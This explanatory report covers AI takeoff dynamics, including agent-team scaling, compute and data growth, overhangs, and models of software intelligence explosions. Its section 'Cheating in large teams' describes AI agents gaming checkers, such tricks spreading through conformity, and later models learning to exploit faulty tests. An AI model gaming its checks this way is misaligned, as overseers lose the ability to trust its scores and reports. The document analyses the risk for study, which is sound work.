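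Researchers ran discussions with 22 different models and found nearly the same participation scores for all of them. But much of that similarity was built in, because the researchers had decided in advance who would talk to whom. The model's ability and habits still matter a great deal, since in identical conditions almost every agent adopted a proposed norm with some models and almost none did with others.

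Moltbook is also weak evidence about what an organised team can do, because its agents had no shared goal or assigned work, and 66% of the accounts showed at least one sign of coordinated fakery. But it counts against the idea that intelligence will emerge automatically once enough agents can talk to one another.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI got a very different result with a large team of agents. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Cole's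 *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that another 17 hours of formal verification followed.

The search took 880,000 agent-hours, which is about a century of continuous work for one agent, but some of that work must have overlapped. If Ord's estimate held for a team of this size, 10,000 agents would achieve as much as one agent using 81 to 625 times as many tokens. A single agent would then have needed between ten months and six years to do the same work. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a large team could give its developer in under four days what would take one agent months or years, if one agent could do it at all.

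The result doesn't show how much of the success came from using many agents. OpenAI used an internal model, and a hundred copies of it might have found the proof in a few weeks. It is also unclear how much the agents found for themselves. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool. If the central idea came from that data, the case is still good evidence that a large team of agents can carry out a difficult proof quickly, but weaker evidence that it can come up with such an idea.

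### Why some problems suit large teams

Mathematics suits large teams partly because a computer can recognise a correct proof. Suppose each agent has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem. One agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of N independent agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is each agent's chance. With 10,000 agents this comes to 63%. A proof checker can then pick out the single correct answer from 9,999 wrong ones. If the team had to vote instead, the correct answer would lose.

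A team of agents gains even more when the problem divides into parts that a computer can check separately. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each of which an agent gets right once in ten tries. The chance of one agent getting all 20 right in a single attempt is 1 in 10^20. But if 50 agents try each step and a checker keeps any correct answer, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole proof succeeds about 90% of the time, with only 1,000 attempts at single steps. Checking each step limits the compounding of small errors that makes long tasks so hard for one agent.

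The example generously assumes that the agents are independent, although copies of one model often fail in the same way. It also assumes that someone already knows the 20 steps, but finding a good plan may be the hardest part of the proof.

Searching for software flaws is also easy to divide among agents, because a large program has many places to look. The AI company Anthropic had a team of agents search for flaws and review one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run, and copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266. Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, but it sent them to a limited set of places, so comparing the two groups' totals doesn't show how much coordination helped.

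Building a complete product is harder to divide and check. The programming company Cursor had a team of agents write a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. An automatic test can check whether a page loads, but it is much harder to test whether thousands of separately written pieces form a program people would want to use.

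Dependencies between steps also limit how much a team can speed up a project. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can begin only after the steps it depends on have finished. If a project has 1,000 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 100, then no team can finish in less than 100 hours. Ten agents might come close to that limit, and even 10,000 could not beat it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of an explosion in technology should consider how much research effort people can use at once, as well as how much they have.

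### Cheating in large teams

A large team is also more likely than a single agent to find a way to fool the checker. If one agent in a thousand would find such a trick on its own, about ten agents in a team of 10,000 will cheat this way, and the others may learn it from them.

Genewein and colleagues cite *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), which describes cheating among AI agents doing research. The case involved whistleblowing too, so a larger team may also be more likely to contain an agent that exposes a cheat.

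Cheating would be more serious if it spread through the kind of conformity that Bertalanič and Fortuna found in debates, because developers may train the next model on a team's accepted solutions. If many of those solutions exploit faults in the checker, the next model learns to exploit them too. Its rising scores will then overstate its ability and could look like rapid progress from outside. Proof checkers are harder to exploit than most tests, so the danger is greater in ordinary software and research, where passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the work is good.

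How a team's agents interact may affect how far a bad habit spreads. Lu and colleagues simulated simple agents that pass a norm to one another. When agents interacted in pairs, a norm that began with 5% of them spread to about 91%. When they met in threes and followed the majority, a norm that began with 5% shrank to under 2%, but one that began with 15% spread to 97%. Small groups that follow the majority might therefore suppress cheating while it is rare, but abruptly fail to do so once it becomes common. However, these agents followed fixed rules, and language models may be easier or harder to persuade.

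### Training agents to work in teams

Most of the teams in these experiments used models that were trained to work alone and then given instructions about their roles. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that this will change because working in parallel will save more time as agents take on longer tasks, giving developers more reason to train them to coordinate.

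The Chinese company Moonshot has already tried this with its model Kimi K2.5. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator to divide up tasks and create helper agents, and left the helpers unchanged. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the team finished 4.5 times faster than one agent and scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6%. This 29% relative gain in score is about three times what Kim and colleagues' best teams gained at browsing, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues fixed the total compute and used other models and a different version of the test.

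If training improves coordination, the curves measured so far may underestimate what large teams will do. At a λ of 0.5, 10,000 agents are equivalent to one agent using 100 times as many tokens, and at 0.7 the multiple is about 630. A training method that raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore make the same 10,000 agents about six times as productive on the developer's existing chips.

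## How quickly can compute and data grow?

Developers use four to five times as much compute each year to train their largest language models. They also keep finding better algorithms and data, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. But a large data centre takes about two years to build, so a sudden jump in ability would probably have to come from a new method that runs on existing chips.

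### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let developers reach the same result with a third of the compute. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to ten. The first two factors alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs.

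Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, has more recent figures.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales while developers train for longer and take a larger share of the world's chips, but neither trend can continue forever. Chip sales have also grown more slowly since 2023, when they grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

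Raw compute growing fourfold a year takes 20 months to grow tenfold and five years to grow a thousandfold. Effective compute growing tenfold a year takes one year and three years, respectively, to grow by the same amounts.

### Algorithms are the least certain factor

The third factor, software improvement, is not well known. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all software improvements, including better data, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Combined with Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending, that range means effective compute grows between 7.5-fold and 188-fold a year. Over three years, it would grow between 420-fold and more than six millionfold.

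The range is so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and because models master most tests too quickly for anyone to measure a long trend. Estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any developer has used to match an existing level of ability. Matching a level can take much less compute than reaching it first, because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

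*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a much lower estimate. The price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, but some of that came from competition between sellers and cheaper hardware. Without those two factors, better algorithms lowered the price about threefold a year.

Multiplying the three factors also assumes they are independent, which they may not be. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. To do equally well, the transformer needed about 1/6 of the compute at 10^15 FLOP and only 1/26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An invention like this saves a larger share of compute as training runs grow, even if nobody improves it. Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from the growth of compute, in which case a chip shortage that slowed compute growth would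 slow algorithmic progress too.

### When a new method meets existing chips

Steady growth in chips could lead to a sudden jump mainly through an overhang, in which a new method can use chips that already exist. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software for powerful AI arrives before the hardware is cheap. In that case, only a few copies can run until chip prices fall.

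The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes a compute overhang before AGI from one after it. Before AGI, somebody might find a much better training method while training runs are still smaller than they could be, and then immediately scale it up. After AGI, the overhang consists of chips that can run copies of the finished system.

A rough calculation shows how large the first kind could be. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. If training ran at 40% of that speed, the site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as the Grok 4 run used. A developer who had tested a new method on 1% of such a site could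 scale it up a hundredfold by using the whole site, without buying more chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had 10% to 15%. The remaining chips are already used to select advertisements, run other companies' models and do scientific work, so a developer that wanted them would have to outbid their current users.

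Better algorithms can produce very large gains. *Computing Overhang* cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the algorithmic gain took 15 years, so it averaged about twofold a year. An overhang produces a jump only if a gain as large as the 15-year total arrives all at once.

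In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks a small team could use very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases as an example. The comparison is weak because far more people are looking for better AI methods than ever tried to improve luggage. It is stronger for neglected methods that few people have tested at scale.

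### How many agents could a training cluster run?

The overhang after AGI is easier to estimate. Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens it trains on. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N per token, since the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. A cluster that finishes training in time T therefore performs 6ND/T operations a second. Once it switches to running the model, it can process

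(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

tokens a second.

If D is 30 trillion tokens and T is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this comes to about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 100,000 agents working at 100 tokens a second each.

The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but is trained on a proportionally larger cluster. The number does grow with the amount of training data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the data, which allows ten times as many copies if the training time stays the same. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate by Davidson that follows this pattern, with 300,000 copies of GPT-4, 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, each writing ten words a second.

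The calculation assumes that the developer stops serving customers and training other models on the cluster. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. If that used as much compute as pre-training and both had to fit into the same 100 days, the cluster would have to be twice as fast, so it could run twice as many agents.

However, the 10 million tokens include those the agents read as well as those they write. If an agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, the cluster can support only about 12,000 agents writing at 100 tokens a second. Long documents reduce the number of agents further, because before writing each token a model has to fetch stored information about everything it has read, and the chips often spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all of Nvidia's newest chips in late 2025, running one large open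 model, could have written 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000.

Chip makers are working on this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

It is harder to say how much human work these tokens represent. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares two approaches. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do the same work as a person. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The example cluster would process about 900 billion tokens a day, equivalent to 3.7 million people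 by the first approach and 110,000 to 1.1 million by the second.

These figures apply only to tasks that the models can do. Davidson also considers a more pessimistic case, in which an early AGI needs a thousand steps to match one second of human thought. That would make the cluster equivalent to about 10,000 people working around the clock. Even then, a single cluster could do as much thinking as the combined staff of all the leading AI companies, which employ only about 10,000 people, many of them not researchers.

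How quickly this workforce could grow is also disputed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI systems with a fixed level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, because each year running them gets ten times cheaper and the compute for running them grows 2.5-fold. The tenfold figure relies partly on falling prices. Replacing it with the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress* would reduce the growth to 7.5-fold a year, which is still far faster than any human workforce grows.

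### What slows the supply of chips

A developer that makes a breakthrough can't quickly get a much larger data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. Most of the sites that will open in 2027 are therefore already under construction. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should have 2.5 times as much computing power as Colossus 2 by January 2028, but keeping up with the trend would require about four times as much. Unless another company opens a larger site by then, growth will fall behind the trend.

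Epoch AI found that the main constraints on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processors.

Electricity may become the tightest limit after that. *Counting AGIs* uses Epoch AI's projection of the largest possible training run for each year to 2040. The largest run grows fourfold a year until 2029, when it reaches 6 × 10^28 FLOP. From 2030, limited power slows growth to about 1.6-fold a year at first, and less later. The largest run therefore grows 64-fold between 2026 and 2029, but takes eight more years to grow another 60-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect room for another 10,000-fold increase before power and other limits stop growth, probably within a decade.

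Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months by around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, developers would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. If training compute now grows fivefold a year, it would grow only about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

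### Why more chips don't always make training faster

Even unlimited chips couldn't finish a training run in an afternoon, because a model learns through a long series of updates, each of which depends on the previous one. Extra chips mainly help by letting each update use a larger batch of examples, which gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the model. Once the estimate is accurate enough, a larger batch adds little.

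In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If B is the batch size, the number of updates needed to reach a given skill level is roughly

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S_min is the number of updates needed with an enormous batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size. With a batch of size B_crit, training takes twice as many updates as S_min. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times as many, so a tenfold increase in chips makes training less than twice as fast.

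The formula fits OpenAI Five's results. An eightfold increase in batch size made its early training about 2.5 times faster, which implies that the critical batch size was about 2.2 times the original. If so, enlarging the batch could not have made that stage more than about 3.2 times faster, however many chips were used.

But the critical size grows during training and tends to be larger for harder tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found some of the highest values in agents learning Dota 2, so multi-agent training may be able to use more chips at once than most other kinds. Developers can also use extra chips to train a larger model, which needs more compute for each update.

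Another problem with larger models is that the chips have to exchange intermediate results. Genewein and colleagues warn that chips can spend more time waiting for data than calculating, so each added chip helps less. Running many separate agents avoids most of this traffic, because each agent needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model. An overhang can therefore produce a large team of agents much faster than it can produce a new model.

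### Money and politics in late 2026

The leading developers can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking over other users' share. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, it reaches that level in three years.

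After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually to keep compute growing fourfold. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

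The companies' finances were already stretched in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need savings, loans or new investors to keep expanding. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors questioned how companies would finance their AI spending and how much they would earn from it. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance, though they don't shut down existing ones.

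Demand for AI was strong, though. In April 2026, Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading developers feared they had bought too little compute. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. A shortage would slow ordinary users, but investors would also see that new data centres could make money. It would also make it more expensive for developers to move chips from paying customers to research.

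Local opposition may slow data centre construction. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can build elsewhere, so the votes probably delay construction more than they limit the total built. Finding a new site adds time to a process that already takes two years.

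Export rules affect who can use advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for such chips in centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. Chinese chips can't easily replace the American ones. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The rule may therefore slow Chinese developers without slowing the American companies that are closest to a possible takeoff.

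### How soon will human text run out?

More compute is less useful without more data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP should use about 40 trillion tokens. A run with 100 times the compute should use ten times as much text, or about 400 trillion tokens.

That may be more than exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the stock of public human text was worth about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and some repeated use, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By the same 20-token rule, this is enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the size of the Grok 4 run. At four- to fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that size in about three years. Those who train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the text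 sooner.

*Counting AGIs* projects that data won't become the main limit until 2038, because Epoch AI's method also counts images, audio and video. But an hour of video may teach a model much less about programming or mathematics than an hour of reading.

### Training on text that models write

Models can produce unlimited text, but it may be worse than human text. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the previous one. The models got steadily worse and eventually produced nonsense, a process known as model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one text out of 10,000. If a model writes 10,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the series can learn it.

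This happens when developers replace the old data, and they don't have to. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that collapse can be avoided by keeping the original human text and adding each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is proportional to

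1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Accumulating data prevents collapse, but that alone doesn't make the next model any better than the first.

A model can improve on its own output if something separates good answers from bad ones. Avi Singh and colleagues (2023) had language models write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept those that passed an automatic check, and trained the models on them. This worked better than training on human solutions alone, and larger models gained more. The check provides information the model lacked about which of its solutions were right.

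Checked data can take a lot of compute to produce. Suppose a model with N parameters solves a problem once in 100 attempts, each L tokens long. Generating the 100 attempts takes 200NL operations, while training on the one correct solution takes 6NL, so producing the data takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it. If the model improves until it succeeds once in ten attempts, the ratio falls to about three. At least where solutions can be checked, the shortage of data therefore becomes mostly a need for more compute, and it eases as models improve.

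Genewein and colleagues expect something similar from everyday use. Companies already use a great deal of compute to answer users, and they could train later models on the best of these answers.

### The supply of practice tasks

Agents need tasks as well as text to train on. A training environment has a simulated place to act, such as a computer with a web browser, along with tasks and a program that scores the results. Self-play supplies new tasks in games, but most useful work has no opponent to provide them. The need for tasks is growing because, as Genewein and colleagues report, the later stages of training have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute use.

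More compute can't fully make up for a shortage of tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that training longer on the same problems soon adds little. A developer with a hundred times the compute would therefore need new problems, and probably harder ones.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue. Epoch's essay also argues that better data may explain more of recent software progress than better algorithms do. If so, a shortage of good environments would slow the growth of effective compute even if chips stayed plentiful.

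AI agents could increase the supply of environments by writing them. This is easiest in programming, where an agent can take an existing program, remove a feature and use the program's tests to check whether another agent has restored it. A simulated company or biology laboratory is much harder to build, because somebody first has to find out how the real one would respond to an agent's actions.

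## Could AI agents doing AI research make progress run away?

If AI agents took over AI research, progress would speed up and might then keep accelerating without further help from people. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the best available estimates, these two effects are almost equal, so small changes in the assumptions determine whether progress is predicted to run away or slow down.

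### The loop, and how long it takes

A developer with more compute can run more research agents and train better ones. The agents find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more agents or train better ones, and those agents do the next round of research.

The agents could improve software, chip designs or the production of chips. Software is the quickest to improve because a developer can copy it onto existing machines. A better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips and somebody has installed them. Raising production can take new factories and machines, and a great deal of money. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples of how long different improvements might take. An agent could rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pre-training takes months. A successor to extreme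 ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on today's chips, could take decades.

A takeoff lasting months would therefore have to come mainly from better software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. More chips would speed up progress further.

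### When does progress accelerate?

Forethought illustrates the question with agents that write research papers. At first the chips can run one agent, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling takes six papers, two agents need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four agents need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of agents keeps doubling.

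Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Two agents write three papers in a month and a half, and every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The tipping point lies between these cases, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

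The same reasoning works for any rate of discovery. Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far, and suppose that

S ∝ E^r

The exponent r is the returns to research. It says how many times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips supply that effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

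2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before and progress accelerates, while if r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long and progress slows. Progress could still be fast for a while as it slows. If the first doubling took a month, the next four would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in 300 days. Forethought thinks this may be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today, which also benefit from extra chips and spending.

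In this simple version, ten times the chips run ten times the agents, so those five doublings would take 30 days instead of 300. But each doubling would still take 1.35 times as long as the last, because that ratio depends only on r. A one-off increase in compute can therefore make software progress much faster for a time, but it can't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

### Why improvements get harder to find

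Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, and some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that already uses half of a chip's computing power, and so can become at most twice as efficient. The paper also describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work fell much more slowly, and each extra 1% of speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so.

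The harder it gets to find improvements, the lower r is. If r is 1, total research has to double for efficiency to double. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so total research would have to grow nearly ninefold. An economy with returns that low wouldn't run away just because machines did the research.

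Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Economists measure this with the exponent λ, which Ord also used for teams of agents. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ at 0.6. They halve it to get a combined exponent, p, of 0.3, because they attribute only half of software progress to researchers' thinking and the rest to experiments, which take compute. Doubling the research workforce then makes progress only about 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(p(1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

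| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, simple formula | With p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The tipping point is still at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to improve a millionfold (20 doublings) before the pace of progress doubled.

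### How researchers estimated r

If efficiency doubles three times while total research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. This makes r easy to measure in principle, but hardly anyone has kept good records of efficiency or research effort.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds, and Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

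Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields are all above 1. Forethought lists them as 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Each estimate rests on a single data point, the average growth in efficiency over several years, and Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published relevant papers. The image recognition figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. It also concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the simple formula concerns how many agents a given set of chips can run.

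A deeper problem is that researchers also got more chips over the same years, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their labour and how much from the hardware. The forum comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while a company's hardware grows fourfold and its effective labour only 1.6-fold. If labour caused all of the improvement, software doubles between two and three times for each doubling of labour, which would be enough for a runaway. If hardware caused nearly all of it, adding a million AI researchers to the same chips might achieve little.

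Davidson and Houlden start from the image recognition figure and adjust it for differences between past research and a fully automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
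| Researchers no longer get larger machines, which offer new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments to r are much larger than the final estimate's distance from the tipping point. The first adjustment doubles r, a compromise between experiments on small models, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and keeping the other steps in proportion would give a final r of about 1.0. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), that the compute needed for experiments could bring the effective value of r below 1.

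Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal percentage changes in r as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above 1 and leads to their odds of about 60% for further acceleration. These odds depend on the width and centre of the range they chose, so a sceptic who started from the chess estimate would get a lower figure.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

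Davidson had modelled an earlier stretch of the takeoff in a report published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. That stretch starts when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and ends when AI could take over all of it. Davidson guessed that training AI able to do all of this work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of it, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible.

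Davidson next estimated how long developers would take to cover that distance. In the simplest calculation, human investment alone raised effective compute by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude took eight years. A more detailed model with further bottlenecks gave 12 years. When Davidson let AI help with research on software and chips, and add to the economic output that pays for them, the time fell to about five years. Across many runs of the model with different assumptions, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and four-fifths of the takeoffs lasted between ten months and 12.5 years.

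The shortest takeoffs mostly came from simulations in which AGI was relatively easy to build. In those, the gap was small and the largest training runs still used only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cross most of the gap just by buying or renting more chips. This is how a sudden increase in compute could lead to a fast takeoff, and it doesn't depend on r being above 1.

Davidson assumed that the algorithms of 2020 would have been good enough for AGI given enough compute, with a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, and that later algorithms only reduce that requirement. The model leaves out shortages of data and training environments, delays in deploying new systems, and sudden breakthroughs. Some of its inputs now look slow. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers would cross four orders of magnitude in four years,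 rather than the eight years in Davidson's simplest calculation.

### Forethought's forecast of 2025

The 2023 forecast follows AI research up to the point where AI systems can do all of it, and Davidson and Houlden start from there. They suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies of an AI system, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress would speed up by much less, because copies duplicate work and experiments still take compute. In interviews about this scenario, five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would become about ten times faster. When they were asked about each source of improvement separately, their answers implied that it would become 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of two to 32 times faster, with a median of eight, partly because earlier AI systems would already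 have made many of the easy improvements.

They also estimate how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. A person learns over 30 years using the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP, and they assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore cut training compute by about four orders of magnitude. They guess that software could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond that, because people spend much of their lives on things other than AI research and brains have physical constraints that software doesn't. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step as well, the total is between six and 16 orders of magnitude. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit.

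The results are probabilities that AI progress which would have taken several years at the recent pace fits into a much shorter time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. In the model, all of that increase comes from software, since the number of chips stays fixed.

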